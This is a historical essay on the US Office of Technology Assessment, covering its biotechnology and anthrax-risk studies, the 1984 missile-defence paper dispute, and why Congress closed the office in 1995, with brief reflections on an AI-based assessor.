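| Require an environmental study and approval before any release | The cost might discourage useful organisms |
| Regulate all genetic engineering, from research to production | The burden might be out of proportion to limited risks |
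| Abolish the guidelines | Some experiments still needed bans or containment |
| Consider controls on all hazardous micro-organisms, engineered or not | Outside the scope of the study |

The third option deserved more attention than it seems to have received. OTA described it as a middle course that would produce data on whether companies complied, how well local committees worked, and where any long-term harm had come from. Without such data, anyone later judging whether the relaxation had been wise would have to rely on the absence of reported accidents.

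Congress passed no comprehensive law. In June 1986 the White House science office divided the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies under existing laws, which was close to the first option, leaving things alone. This is weak evidence of OTA's influence, since the government could have done the same without a report.

At least one newspaper covered the study carefully. A few weeks after the study came out, The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported that the early fears of dangerous new microbes had proved ill-founded, but that the techniques still carried some risk and the guidelines did not bind industry. It also kept the qualifier "crude" when it quoted OTA's estimate of the economic benefits.

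OTA had limited the study to uses in organisms other than humans. It suggested that Congress could set up a commission on human uses, or extend an existing presidential commission on medical ethics so that it could take up the subject. The existing commission published a report on human genetic engineering, *Splicing Life* (1982), but it did so because of a letter that religious leaders had sent to President Carter in 1980, before OTA had reported.

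### Who may stop research, and who must prove it safe

Even a government convinced by a forecast needs a lawful way to act on it. *Constitutional Constraints on Regulation*, an appendix to OTA's 1981 report, examined how far the US government could restrain research. According to OTA, scientists had almost unlimited freedom to think, speak and write. The government could regulate experiments because they were actions, but courts would probably require it to have a compelling reason and use the least drastic means. Protecting health or the environment was a compelling reason, but a belief that there are things people should not know was not.

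Withholding money was much easier. The government had no constitutional duty to pay for science, so it could refuse grants or attach conditions to them, as long as it did not discriminate without a compelling reason. OTA thought this could achieve much of what direct regulation might, including preventing some knowledge from being acquired. But it would be hard to tell which molecular biology research might lead to the unwanted knowledge. Congress would have to leave a lot of discretion to the funding agency, which was likely to be unsympathetic or even hostile to the restrictions if it saw its job as promoting research.

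An AI-based assessor is partly meant to supply that missing prediction. It would do nothing about the second problem, because a hostile funder can ignore even a good forecast. Funders also have no control over companies that pay for their own work.

OTA thought regulating applications was the safest course constitutionally, because the harms were more tangible and free speech was seldom involved. But regulating applications comes too late when a dangerous method is already in print. The appendix covered physical harm from doing experiments and cultural harm from knowledge, but not physical harm from published knowledge, which is the hardest case for anyone forecasting research hazards.

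The 1986 memorandum came closer to that case. A House task force on science policy had asked OTA to look at everything that restricts research, and OTA grouped the restrictions by the stage of a project they affect. Controls on topic affect what people study, and include funding decisions and a scientist's private refusal to do military work. Controls on procedure, such as containment rules, affect how they study it. Controls on communication affect who hears about the results and when. OTA found that controls had become widespread and cumulative, and warned that governments might add them piecemeal without noticing their combined effect.

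The memorandum also returned to the burden of proof. OTA had explained in 1981 that researchers can show that a virus causes a disease, but nobody can show that recombinant DNA will never cause harm. If work must stop until scientists prove it safe, it may therefore never resume, but regulators who wait for proof of danger may have to wait for an accident. By 1986 OTA saw the burden moving towards researchers, particularly over publication. Under a scheme proposed in 1980, cryptographers would decide which of their papers to submit to the National Security Agency for review. The National Science Foundation had begun requiring grant holders to report results that might affect national defence.

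A National Academy of Sciences panel had proposed a stricter test for limiting the publication of university research. Under it, the government would step in only if the technology met four conditions: it was moving quickly from science to application, had a direct military use or involved production techniques, would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term advantage, and was not available from a less secure source abroad. A version of this test could help an AI-based assessor because it turns a vague worry about dangerous knowledge into questions a forecaster can try to answer. The last condition is especially useful, since suppressing a paper achieves little if another country will publish the same result.

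The memorandum also described a second case from Cambridge, and this time the city banned the work. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little had built a laboratory there to test chemical warfare agents for the Defense Department. The city's scientific advisers examined worst-case accidents and judged them unlikely but not impossible. A consultant estimated that one such accident might put between 10 and 30 members of the public within range of a lethal dose. The company objected, fairly, that the advisers had never estimated the probability of such an accident, but a city may reasonably refuse a small risk to bystanders when the benefit goes to somebody else. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the ban in August 1985. Few university scientists defended the firm, although many had fought local rules on recombinant DNA.

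### Field tests of engineered organisms

OTA examined some questions early enough for Congress to act, including the outdoor release of genetically engineered organisms. In 1981 it offered Congress the option of requiring an environmental study before each release, but Congress did not take it up. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a University of California test of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost, because NIH had not properly examined the environmental effects. The first tests went ahead in 1987.

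OTA returned to the subject in *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988), which examined the genetic and ecological issues in field tests. It concluded that the small tests then planned or likely in the next few years would probably not cause widespread or hard-to-control environmental problems, as long as regulators reviewed the tests properly. It favoured matching scrutiny to the likely risk.

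OTA's advice supported the case-by-case reviews of tests that federal agencies were already doing. The agencies later moved further in the direction OTA had suggested. In 1993 the Department of Agriculture began letting developers of some engineered crops notify it of a field test instead of applying for a permit. OTA's influence on this change was probably modest, because the National Research Council had given similar advice in 1989 and the department had several years of its own results by 1993.

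### The anthrax estimate

OTA's best-known estimate of biological danger comes from its August 1993 report on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which compared hypothetical nuclear, chemical and biological attacks on Washington. OTA estimated that one of these attacks, using anthrax, would kill between 130,000 and 3 million people.

OTA's range of 130,000 to 3 million deaths covers separate cases with different weather, rather than uncertainty about a single event. The estimate was 130,000 to 460,000 deaths in the mildest case and 1 million to 3 million in the worst. In every case, OTA assumed that the attack worked and that the people in its path had no protection. OTA was comparing what weapons could do and did not estimate how likely anyone was to carry out such an attack.

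Others soon cited the number without most of this context. In 1999 Thomas Inglesby and other members of a working group on civilian biodefence repeated the full range in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, in an article advising doctors and health officials how to respond to an anthrax attack. They kept the city, the size of the attack and a comparison to a hydrogen bomb, but left out the weather cases. The group used the range again in its 2002 update. This was reasonable for planning an emergency response, which has to assume that an attack has happened, but a legislature deciding how much to spend also needs to know how likely an attack is, and the range doesn't include that.

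Policy had changed a good deal by the time the article appeared. In 1996 Congress paid for training city emergency services to deal with chemical and biological attacks, and in 1997 the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. It is hard to say how much OTA's estimate contributed, because a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, which would have alarmed Congress anyway. The cult had also tried to spread anthrax in 1993 and failed to make anyone seriously ill, despite having money and trained scientists. That failure is a reason to doubt scenarios in which everything works for the attacker.

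In 1999 GAO told Congress that the government was spending on defences against chemical and biological terrorism without a sound assessment of which attacks were likely, and urged that one be made. Congress might have asked OTA to do that work, or at least to explain its own figure, but had closed it four years earlier. An AI-based assessor that published casualty estimates would have to state the probability and the main conditions in the same sentence as the number, since few people who repeat a figure check the original.

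The 1981 report also gave a much quieter warning that no federal agency regulated the possession or use of dangerous micro-organisms, except those that cause serious disease in animals, although some rules covered transport between states. OTA suggested that Congress might want to consider the matter. In 1996, Congress ordered controls on transfers of the most dangerous organisms. In 2002, after somebody had sent anthrax through the post and killed five people, it finally required laboratories to register before keeping them.

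## The 1984 missile-defence paper the Pentagon wanted withdrawn

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defences that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight and make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars" because some of the proposed weapons were lasers and particle beams in space.

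OTA expected Congress to ask about the idea, so that spring it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked for the office before. In November, when Carter was about halfway through his study, two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Democrat Paul Tsongas and Republican Larry Pressler, asked OTA to publish his findings in time for hearings in April 1984. OTA issued the study as a background paper, which did not need the Board's approval.

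### Carter's argument

Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, considered whether weapons that hit missiles shortly after launch could be part of a perfect or near-perfect defence of American cities. He called a defence near-perfect if no more than 100 megatons got through, about 1 per cent of the Soviet arsenal. He admitted that this limit was generous, since 5 megatons on the ten largest cities could kill several million people.

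One of his reasons for pessimism was that defending cities takes many more interceptors than defending missile silos. Suppose the Soviet Union fires one warhead at each of ten missile silos, and the United States needs to save only one silo. It can choose which one at the last moment and protect it with a single interceptor. But to save ten cities, it has to prepare for all ten warheads falling on any one of them. A ground-based interceptor covers only a small area, so each city needs ten interceptors, or 100 altogether. If the Soviet Union doubles its warheads, the silo defence needs one more interceptor and the city defence needs 100 more.

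Weapons that hit missiles at launch would avoid this problem, but Carter found a countermeasure to every one that had been proposed. The Soviet Union could attack the satellites, shield its missiles or build faster ones. Studies for the Pentagon had found that by carrying a quarter less payload, a missile about the size of the American MX could finish its powered flight in under a minute instead of three. That would leave a laser much less time to find and destroy it. In general, engineers could build the countermeasures with existing technology, but not the defence.

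The Soviet Union could also redesign its forces to do the most harm to cities, and deliver nuclear weapons by bomber, cruise missile or cargo ship. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had pointed out that an expert once said the atomic bomb would never go off. Carter answered such comparisons by saying that nature doesn't change its behaviour to defeat an engineer, but the Soviet Union would.

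Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was so unlikely that the public should not expect one and the government should not base its policy on it. He acknowledged that nobody could prove this, and he gave no probability. He left open whether a partial defence, such as one protecting missile silos, was worth having. He also complained that the programme's goal was unclear. Weinberger had said on television that the system should be "thoroughly reliable and total", but the Pentagon's general counsel, William Taft, later wrote that its purpose was to deter war, not to save lives if war broke out.

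The Pentagon's own technical study, *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), came out the same month and presented a research plan as feasible. Both findings could be right, since research can be worth doing even if a near-perfect shield is unlikely. Politically, though, Carter had made the president's stated goal look unrealistic.

### The request for withdrawal

Pressler released the paper on 24 April. The next day John Gibbons, OTA's director, read large parts of it to the committee and appeared to agree with its conclusion. Politicians and commentators soon treated the paper as OTA's official view.

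On 4 June Taft, by then deputy secretary of defence, asked OTA to withdraw the paper because of its "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". The most detailed account of the dispute is a hostile one, Michael Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published that November. Technical criticism came from the Pentagon's SDI study team, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and from Robert Jastrow and two other prominent physicists. Much of the public argument that year was about how many laser satellites a defence would need. SDI's supporters thought the sceptics' estimates were far too high. Correcting such a mistake would have lowered the estimated cost of the defence, but it would not have answered Carter's points about bombers or faster missiles.

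The charge that Carter had disclosed secrets was more awkward for OTA. He had full access to classified information and had spent three days at the Livermore weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on Excalibur, a plan for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. He said he could describe the subject adequately without using secrets because its important features depended on well-known physics. But a Livermore scientist told Senator Ted Stevens that the paper revealed ideas nobody had published openly.

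OTA had handled the security check badly. In March, Carter and Peter Sharfman, who ran OTA's international security programme, gave a draft to an official in the Army's missile defence office and asked for an opinion. On 10 April the official returned it, warning that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Department of Energy and the Pentagon's SDI office. According to Warner, Carter and Sharfman never asked the SDI office to clear the draft, and apparently never consulted the Department of Energy. OTA sent it to the Board less than two weeks after the official's warning.

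It is still unclear whether the paper gave away any real secrets. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to ask for a criminal investigation, because it would have had to say which passages were sensitive and admit that its own procedures were lax. Senator James McClure, a Republican, asked the FBI to investigate anyway. The FBI said it could act only at the request of the Board or one of the agencies involved, and it opened no investigation. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican member of the Board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into the matter.

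Gibbons responded to Taft by asking three outsiders to read the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms. Charles Townes had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, and had led two Pentagon task forces on where to base the MX missile. Glenn Kent was a retired Air Force lieutenant general. William Perry had run the Pentagon's research under President Jimmy Carter. All three praised the paper in telephone interviews and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it. He reported this to the Board in July, and OTA refused the Pentagon's request.

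Warner objected that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to strategic defence, but offered evidence only about Townes. Carter's paper provides better grounds for the complaint, because it quotes Townes calling a perfect defence "quite impractical" and thanks Kent for his help. Two of the three reviewers therefore already had some connection with the work. Their advice may well have been right, and their military credentials made it hard to dismiss them as peace campaigners. But Gibbons chose them after the dispute had begun, and could have included somebody who believed in SDI. An AI-based assessor could avoid some of this suspicion by naming its reviewers before anyone knows the forecast.

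### The Heritage Foundation's case

Much of Warner's criticism was about procedure, and a good deal of it was fair. Carter had co-chaired a forum on space defence for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI. He had no advisory panel to challenge him. The paper cost $29,700, just $300 below the amount the director could spend without the Board's approval. Even OTA's advisory council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied and warned him against publishing anything similarly flawed.

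Warner also thought the problem went beyond one paper. In January 1984 OTA held a workshop on arms control in space, and he could find only one participant who clearly sympathised with strategic defence. The workshop's chairman, McGeorge Bundy, had called Reagan's speech one of the most irresponsible by a president in the nuclear age.

However, Warner did not want to close OTA. He wrote that Congress needed analysis independent of industry, lobbies and the executive branch, and that OTA's overall quality control seemed as careful as that of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office. He wanted the Board to approve every publication, and OTA to state that Carter's paper was not an official finding. He also proposed printing an agency's comments in any report that relied on its information, as GAO did. That would have helped in this case, because readers could have compared Carter's reasoning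 with the Pentagon's objections. His proposal to let advisory panels veto reports they considered biased or inaccurate would have been a mistake, because industry members could have used the veto to block the drug-cost study.

### The reports of 1985 and 1988

The Board had already ordered a full assessment of missile defence in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper appeared. This time OTA used its normal process. Guyford Stever, who had been President Ford's science adviser, chaired the advisory panel for OTA's 1985 report. The panel's members, including Carter, came from weapons laboratories, industry and universities. *Science and Congress*, a history of the office in The New Atlantis, describes the report as more balanced, thorough and equivocal than Carter's paper, but still discouraging for SDI's supporters.

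The third study, *SDI* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), was much more technically detailed. According to The New Atlantis, OTA concluded in the classified version, which was about 900 pages long, that the defence could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. OTA was especially worried about the software, which would have to work the first time anyone used it in a war.

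The findings leaked before publication. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* repeated a report that the system would "likely" fail catastrophically in its first battle, but OTA had written of a "significant probability" of such a failure. Gibbons and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, explained in a joint letter to the *Washington Post* that the two phrases did not mean the same thing. A Heritage Foundation paper, *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), then cited the letter as showing that the chance of failure was remote. That does not follow, since a one-in-five chance is significant without being likely, and few people would call it remote. OTA could have prevented some of this confusion by giving a rough range for the probability.

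Democrats used the 1988 report to argue for cutting SDI's budget. Shuger, in *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People*, suggested that OTA might already have defeated the programme. This probably gives OTA too much credit, because the Pentagon's own advisers were losing enthusiasm for the original plan. In the same week as the leak, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that a panel under Robert Everett had recommended replacing the first set of space weapons with cheaper and much less effective ground-based rockets.

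The government's ambitions had shrunk too. Caldwell's *Star Wars* (1985), a State Department seminar paper, already described a move away from a leak-proof defence. In 1987 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a first phase that could destroy at least 30 per cent of incoming Soviet warheads. Carter had put the Soviet arsenal at 8,000 to 10,000 warheads, so a defence that only just met this requirement would let through 5,600 to 7,000 in an all-out attack. It might still have helped deter an attack by making the outcome less certain, but it would not have protected the cities.

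The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the US government abandoned the X-ray laser soon afterwards. The United States later deployed missile defences, mostly using rockets that collide with a warhead. By 2010 Carter was the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of buying weapons. He told a conference that these systems could handle a limited attack but not thousands of warheads, according to Garamone's *Cold War Finale Made Missile Defense Possible* (2010). That is consistent with his 1984 conclusion, though he was hardly a neutral judge of it. Nobody has been able to test the conclusion fully, because the full system was never built and the Soviet Union no longer exists. President Trump revived the goal of a nationwide shield in January 2025, again with interceptors in space.

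### What protected OTA, and what the dispute cost

Taft could ask OTA to withdraw the paper but could not order it to, because OTA worked for Congress. If Carter had written it for an office inside the Pentagon, Taft could probably have just ordered the office's director to withdraw it. The Pentagon did not control OTA's budget either. Congress raised it from $14.84 million in fiscal year 1984 to $15.55 million in fiscal year 1985. Republicans controlled the Senate but not the House, so they could not have cut it on their own.

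The Board helped mainly by not disowning the paper or asking for the FBI investigation that McClure wanted. Its members did not have to defend the paper, because the Board had not approved it. A Republican senator had helped to request the paper and had released it himself, which made it harder to present the affair as a Democratic plot. Outside review gave Gibbons a respectable reason to refuse to withdraw the paper, but it doesn't seem to have changed the minds of OTA's critics.

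The dispute hurt OTA in other ways. In May the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak had likened it to a rogue elephant that could not be trusted with secrets. In December the CIA refused to give Sharfman secret publications for the full missile-defence study, although it had apparently let OTA staff read similar material in 1980. The CIA's internal memorandum *Requests from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for Briefing and Publications* (1984) suggested giving "tightened security" as the reason. Briggs (1984), in *Letter to Peter Sharfman from Charles A. Briggs*, politely declined to help further. Neither document gives Carter's paper as a reason, but the CIA kept the Evans and Novak column in the same file as the memorandum. An assessment office that depends on an agency for secret information can lose access to it even if its budget is not cut.

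The political damage lasted longer. At the Board meeting in March 1984, before the paper was published, Stevens had warned that taking on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, accused the office of being obsessed with proving that SDI was misguided. By then OTA had published three discouraging reports, which Helms could present as a campaign, though they could equally have been honest answers to much the same question. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says that the reports soured many of SDI's supporters in Congress on the office. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) attributes OTA's closure to a political grudge, though there were other reasons.

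OTA probably could not have reached the same conclusion without looking partisan to SDI's committed supporters. Warner counted about four opponents of SDI for every sympathiser on the panel for the 1985 study and called this unbalanced. But Carter had written that informed specialists appeared to agree with him about a perfect defence. If he was right, an evenly divided panel would have misled Congress about expert opinion, and a representative panel was bound to look biased. Neither man cited a survey of experts, which might have helped settle the matter.

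SDI also had critics with no connection to OTA, including James Schlesinger, who had been defence secretary under two Republican presidents (American Institute of Physics, 1987). When the American Physical Society published a sceptical study of directed-energy weapons in 1987, the Heritage Foundation rejected that too. Holmes, in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, complained that the physicists had neglected weapons that could be ready sooner, military tactics and the nature of the Soviet threat. These were reasonable criticisms of the study's scope, but they did not show that lasers in space would work.

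Better procedure might still have persuaded people who had not made up their minds, and it would have given opponents less to use against OTA. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) describes an exchange at a House hearing in December 2019. Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, brought up the Heritage Foundation's 1984 accusation that OTA had leaked sensitive information. Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist, said that reading OTA's work on SDI could have saved taxpayers $25 billion. Foster was assuming that Congress would have cancelled the whole programme, which OTA never recommended. Posey's complaint was about a security check that OTA could have done properly in 1984 without changing Carter's conclusion.

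## Why Congress closed the office in 1995

In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in forty years. In their manifesto, the Contract with America, they had promised to start by shrinking Congress itself. They repeated the promise in February 1995, saying they would cut committee staffs by a third and reduce Congress's budget (Congressional Record, 1995). Party leaders soon added OTA to the planned cuts. Kunkle, writing while OTA was still open, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that CRS could probably take over many of OTA's duties.

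OTA was badly placed to defend itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House never formally appointed its six members of the Board for the new Congress, so the senators continued without them. The Act of 1972 required the chair to come from the House that year. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had run the glass company Corning, was in line for the job, and one Democrat spoke in debate as though Houghton already had it. It is unclear whether House leaders left the seats empty to weaken OTA or because they saw no point in filling them.

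### Three votes in the House

On 15 June 1995 the House Appropriations Committee reported a bill to fund Congress for fiscal year 1996. The bill contained no money for OTA, not even to finish studies already under way. The committee suggested that CRS or GAO could take over any functions worth keeping, and that the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutions could supply the rest.

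The full House took up the bill on 21 June. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed restoring OTA with $18.6 million. Houghton offered a substitute that would give CRS $15 million to take over OTA's staff and work. Henry Hyde, a conservative Republican from Illinois, told the House that Houghton's plan would cut OTA's $22 million budget by 32 per cent and eliminate 50 of its 190 jobs (Congressional Record, 21 June 1995).

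To find the money, Houghton took about $16.6 million from the rest of the Library of Congress, which CRS belongs to. This gave his opponents a new argument. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, warned that the Library would lose 306 jobs and said the Librarian had called him twice to urge a no vote. Fazio replied that the bill was $26 million below its spending ceiling, so negotiators could compensate the Library later.

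The House accepted Houghton's substitute by 228 votes to 201, but then voted 214 to 213 against adding the amended proposal to the bill. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, describes the uproar that followed. Democrats charged that Republican leaders had ignored two of their members who were still trying to vote. The next day the majority leader, Dick Armey, defended the procedure but conceded that many members felt cheated, especially Republicans who had supported Houghton. The leaders agreed to set the result aside and hold the vote again.

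The Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that the House approved Houghton's amendment on 22 June by 220 votes to 204. About thirty Republicans voted for it, and nearly all its opponents were Republicans. Minutes after the vote, Packard complained about the $16.5 million that the House had taken from the Library. The following week Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat, told his constituents in *Congressional Reform* (1995) that the House bill would downsize OTA. Later accounts conflict on whether the amendment passed. The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA says that it did not, but also quotes a Senate report saying that the House had adopted it.

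### The Senate and the final bill

OTA had less protection in the Senate. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who wanted to abolish it, chaired the subcommittee that funded Congress, and the Senate's Republican caucus had already endorsed abolition. On 18 July the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a version of the bill that would close the office.

Two days later Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, offered an amendment to preserve OTA's functions. The Senate voted 54 to 45 to table it, which kills an amendment without a direct vote on its merits. By the end of July, COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from a newsletter for social scientists, reported that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on closure. They could have compromised, but Packard had promised to fight for closure in the negotiations even though the House had voted against it,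 and Mack also wanted closure.

When the final version of the bill reached the House on 6 September, members could only accept or reject it as a whole. It provided $6,115,000 for an orderly shutdown, including severance pay, according to the Congressional Record (1995). The Congressional Research Service gives only $3.6 million for 1996, so the larger figure probably included money left over from the year before. President Clinton vetoed the bill in October because Congress had not yet funded most of the rest of the government, and signed a similar one in November. OTA had already closed at the end of September.

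OTA's staff worked until the last week. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reported that OTA expected to issue 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with about 50 in a normal year. Some would be issued as photocopies because there was no time to print them. Staff had to abandon several large studies, including one on how to protect people if terrorists or small countries obtained weapons of mass destruction that they could not build themselves.

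### How the law outlived the agency

The Act of 1972 gave OTA powers but no money. Under the US Constitution, the Treasury can pay out money only when Congress has appropriated it. Fazio's amendment would have appropriated $18,620,000 for the expenses "necessary to carry out the provisions of" the Act. Without an appropriation, the Act still authorised a director, a staff and a Board, but nobody could lawfully pay salaries or rent.

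To abolish OTA by repeal, its opponents would have had to change the law and probably debate whether Congress needed technology assessment at all. Omitting its funding from a spending bill was much easier. It also put the burden on OTA's defenders, who had to write an amendment, take money from somebody else, and win in the House, the Senate and the final negotiations. They won in the House, but the agency still closed. An AI-based assessor that depended on a yearly appropriation could be closed just as easily, however firmly its founding law described its duties.

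Because the Act remains in force, Congress could reopen OTA just by appointing a Board and appropriating money.

### The Republican case and the money saved

Packard called OTA's service invaluable and its staff "good, solid professionals". His main argument for closing the office was that Congress was about to cut programmes across the government and should start with itself. The House bill reduced the spending it covered by $155 million, or 8.2 per cent. Packard calculated that a similar reduction across the federal budget would lower the deficit by more than $130 billion in one year.

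He also thought Congress could keep OTA's essential functions without keeping the agency. He said that several other bodies wrote similar reports and that OTA had spread into subjects beyond science. Some of its studies had arrived too late to be useful. It had also declined to examine the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Charles Taylor, a North Carolina Republican, said that Congress should cut its costs as IBM and General Motors had done. This was a reasonable argument, because a legislator who planned to cut services that voters relied on would have had trouble explaining why his own advisers were exempt.

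Houghton replied to the House that he had spent his business career cutting costs and had never cut research. Sherwood Boehlert, another New York Republican, said the public had asked Congress "to do more with less—not to do more knowing less".

Closing OTA saved a small amount of money. The Senate committee's bill came to $2.2 billion, which AIP reported was $200 million less than current spending, so the legislative branch was spending about $2.4 billion in fiscal year 1995. OTA's $22 million was about 0.9 per cent of that spending and roughly a tenth of the $200 million reduction, although shutdown costs reduced the saving in the first year.

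Houghton's plan, however, would have saved $7 million, so closing OTA would save only $15 million more, and the House bill was $26 million below its spending ceiling. The same bill cut GAO by $56 million, more than twice OTA's budget, without closing the agency. The need to save money explains why Congress wanted cuts in 1995, but not why it abolished OTA instead of shrinking it.

Symbolism explains more of the decision to close OTA. Packard told members that the vote would show whether they were serious about downsizing their own agencies. Few voters would be as impressed by a 32 per cent cut as by the abolition of a government office. OTA was also small enough to abolish without much disruption, unlike GAO.

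### Overlap with GAO and CRS

Some of the overlap Packard complained about was real. In the early 1990s the Social Security Administration planned to spend more than $1 billion on new computers and networks. GAO had already pointed out problems with the plan when Congress asked OTA for its own assessment. According to The New Atlantis, OTA thought the upgrade was sound but found that the agency had not worked out how the new computers would improve its service. Supporters credited the study with saving $368 million, which, if even roughly right, would have justified paying for a second review.

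Duplication is a less convincing reason for the closure, because the House and Senate committees disagreed about who could do the work. The House committee said that CRS could take over any necessary work. The Senate committee thought that CRS and OTA differed so much in purpose, methods and management that merging them would substantially harm CRS.

Congress also did not fund another agency to take over OTA's work. The House committee's bill gave CRS only $1,000 more and began cutting GAO's budget by 25 per cent over two years. David Skaggs, a Colorado Democrat, pointed out that neither agency had room for new duties. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002. If Congress had closed OTA mainly to consolidate its work, it would presumably have moved some of the money or staff, so it seems to have decided that it could manage without most of the work.

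### Slow studies

OTA's major studies normally took 18 months to two years, which gave its critics good reason to complain. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said reports had come out after Congress wrote the legislation they might have influenced. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted to Leary that this sometimes happened, but said staff could provide interim reports or testify during a study. According to Houghton, OTA staff testified to committees more than once a week at the office's busiest.

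Congress had paid for equally slow studies for years, so slowness alone cannot explain why it closed the office in 1995.

The time a full study took mattered more after the majority changed. A new committee chair who requested one in January 1995 would have received it between July 1996 and January 1997, when that Congress was nearly or completely over. OTA closed nine months into that Congress, so unless it had worked much faster than usual, new chairs had to judge it without having received a full study they had requested.

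OTA could finish smaller jobs faster. In September 1994 Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, asked OTA what it would cost telephone companies to make new equipment compatible with legal wiretaps. The industry and the FBI had given Congress very different figures. Oxley had preliminary results by June 1995 and expected the final report in July. He spoke in favour of Houghton's amendment. An AI-based assessor could probably produce a first draft much faster than OTA did, although outside review and board approval would still take time.

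### Suspicions of bias

Some Republicans had distrusted OTA since the missile-defence dispute of 1984, and The New Atlantis concludes that their resentment later hurt the office. The voting in 1995 offers only limited support for that view. Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, Republicans who had raised concerns about OTA in 1984, sponsored the Senate amendment to save its functions.

Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican, chaired the House subcommittee on military research, which had just added $800 million to missile-defence programmes. He said much of the argument for the increase came from OTA's studies, including its work on the spread of missiles. Packard did not accuse OTA of bias in his speeches on the amendments. Doug Bereuter, a Nebraska Republican who voted to save OTA, made the harshest criticism of a support agency that day when he called GAO's work increasingly shoddy and said it had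 neglected requests from Republicans.

Politicians do not always admit to a grudge, so the lack of accusations does not prove that nobody held one. If five of the senators who voted to table Hollings's amendment had switched sides, the motion would have failed by 49 votes to 50. Old suspicions could easily have swayed five senators, but they do not seem to have been the leaders' main reason for closing OTA.

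### Too few members who needed it

Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists attributes the closure to a lack of demand from members of Congress. The rules on requesting studies support her explanation. Committee chairs made most requests, so when the Republicans took over the House, OTA lost all of its established clients there at once. Only 31 members had ever served on the Board, where they could see the work directly.

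John Gibbons, who had left OTA to become Clinton's science adviser, told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." OTA's supporters similarly said that the new chairs and members knew little about the office.

But ignorance cannot fully explain the closure. Packard had served on the House science committee for years and knew OTA's work. Walker voted against OTA even though he chaired that committee, which should have been one of its most natural clients. 220 members of the House and 45 senators were willing to keep at least part of OTA, but too few of them depended on it for something they had to do. A chair who needed OTA's work to pass a bill would have had more reason to fight for it in the final negotiations than a supporter who could vote for an amendment and then accept defeat.

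People outside Congress also wanted OTA's reports. The Government Printing Office sold 48,000 copies in 1980 alone, but the buyers had no vote on OTA's appropriation.

Bruce Bimber made this argument more precisely. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* quotes him as writing that OTA's contribution to policy was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". The essay adds that neutrality had left OTA with few enemies but no group committed to protecting it. The neutrality that Bimber had described as a survival strategy therefore gave committees less reason to attack OTA without making them need it.

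The essay then suggests that OTA might have survived by taking sides and relying on one party's support. That seems unlikely, because for most of OTA's existence the obvious choice would have been the Democrats, who controlled the House, and they lost both chambers in 1994.

### What protected the Congressional Budget Office

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, two years after OTA, to provide budget analysis independent of the president. In 1995 the two offices had similar budgets, and their money came from the same bill. But the law required CBO to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approved, and Congress used the estimates to enforce its own budget rules. This made CBO's estimates much harder for committees to ignore than OTA's reports.

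The new majority had just made itself more dependent on CBO. Earlier in 1995, Congress had passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act to discourage federal laws that force states and cities to spend money without helping them pay. The act required CBO to estimate whether a bill would impose costs above $50 million. If it would, a member could raise a point of order, a formal objection that can stop the bill unless the House votes to continue.

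Immediately after the House voted to save OTA on 22 June, William Clinger, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed moving $1.1 million from the American Folklife Center in the Library of Congress to CBO. He argued that the new law would fail without credible estimates, and said little about the quality of CBO's work. Tom Davis, a Virginia Republican, said that without the money the law would "have no teeth". Fazio opposed the amendment only because it took the money from the Folklife Center, and thought CBO needed at least $2.5 million. Members of both parties therefore wanted to give CBO more, while even Houghton's plan to rescue OTA included a large cut.

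CBO could also displease powerful people. In 1994 its analysis hurt President Clinton's health plan by finding that the plan would increase the deficit at first. When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they chose a new director, June O'Neill, and kept the office. Even if they had disliked her estimates, they would still have needed somebody to produce budget estimates.

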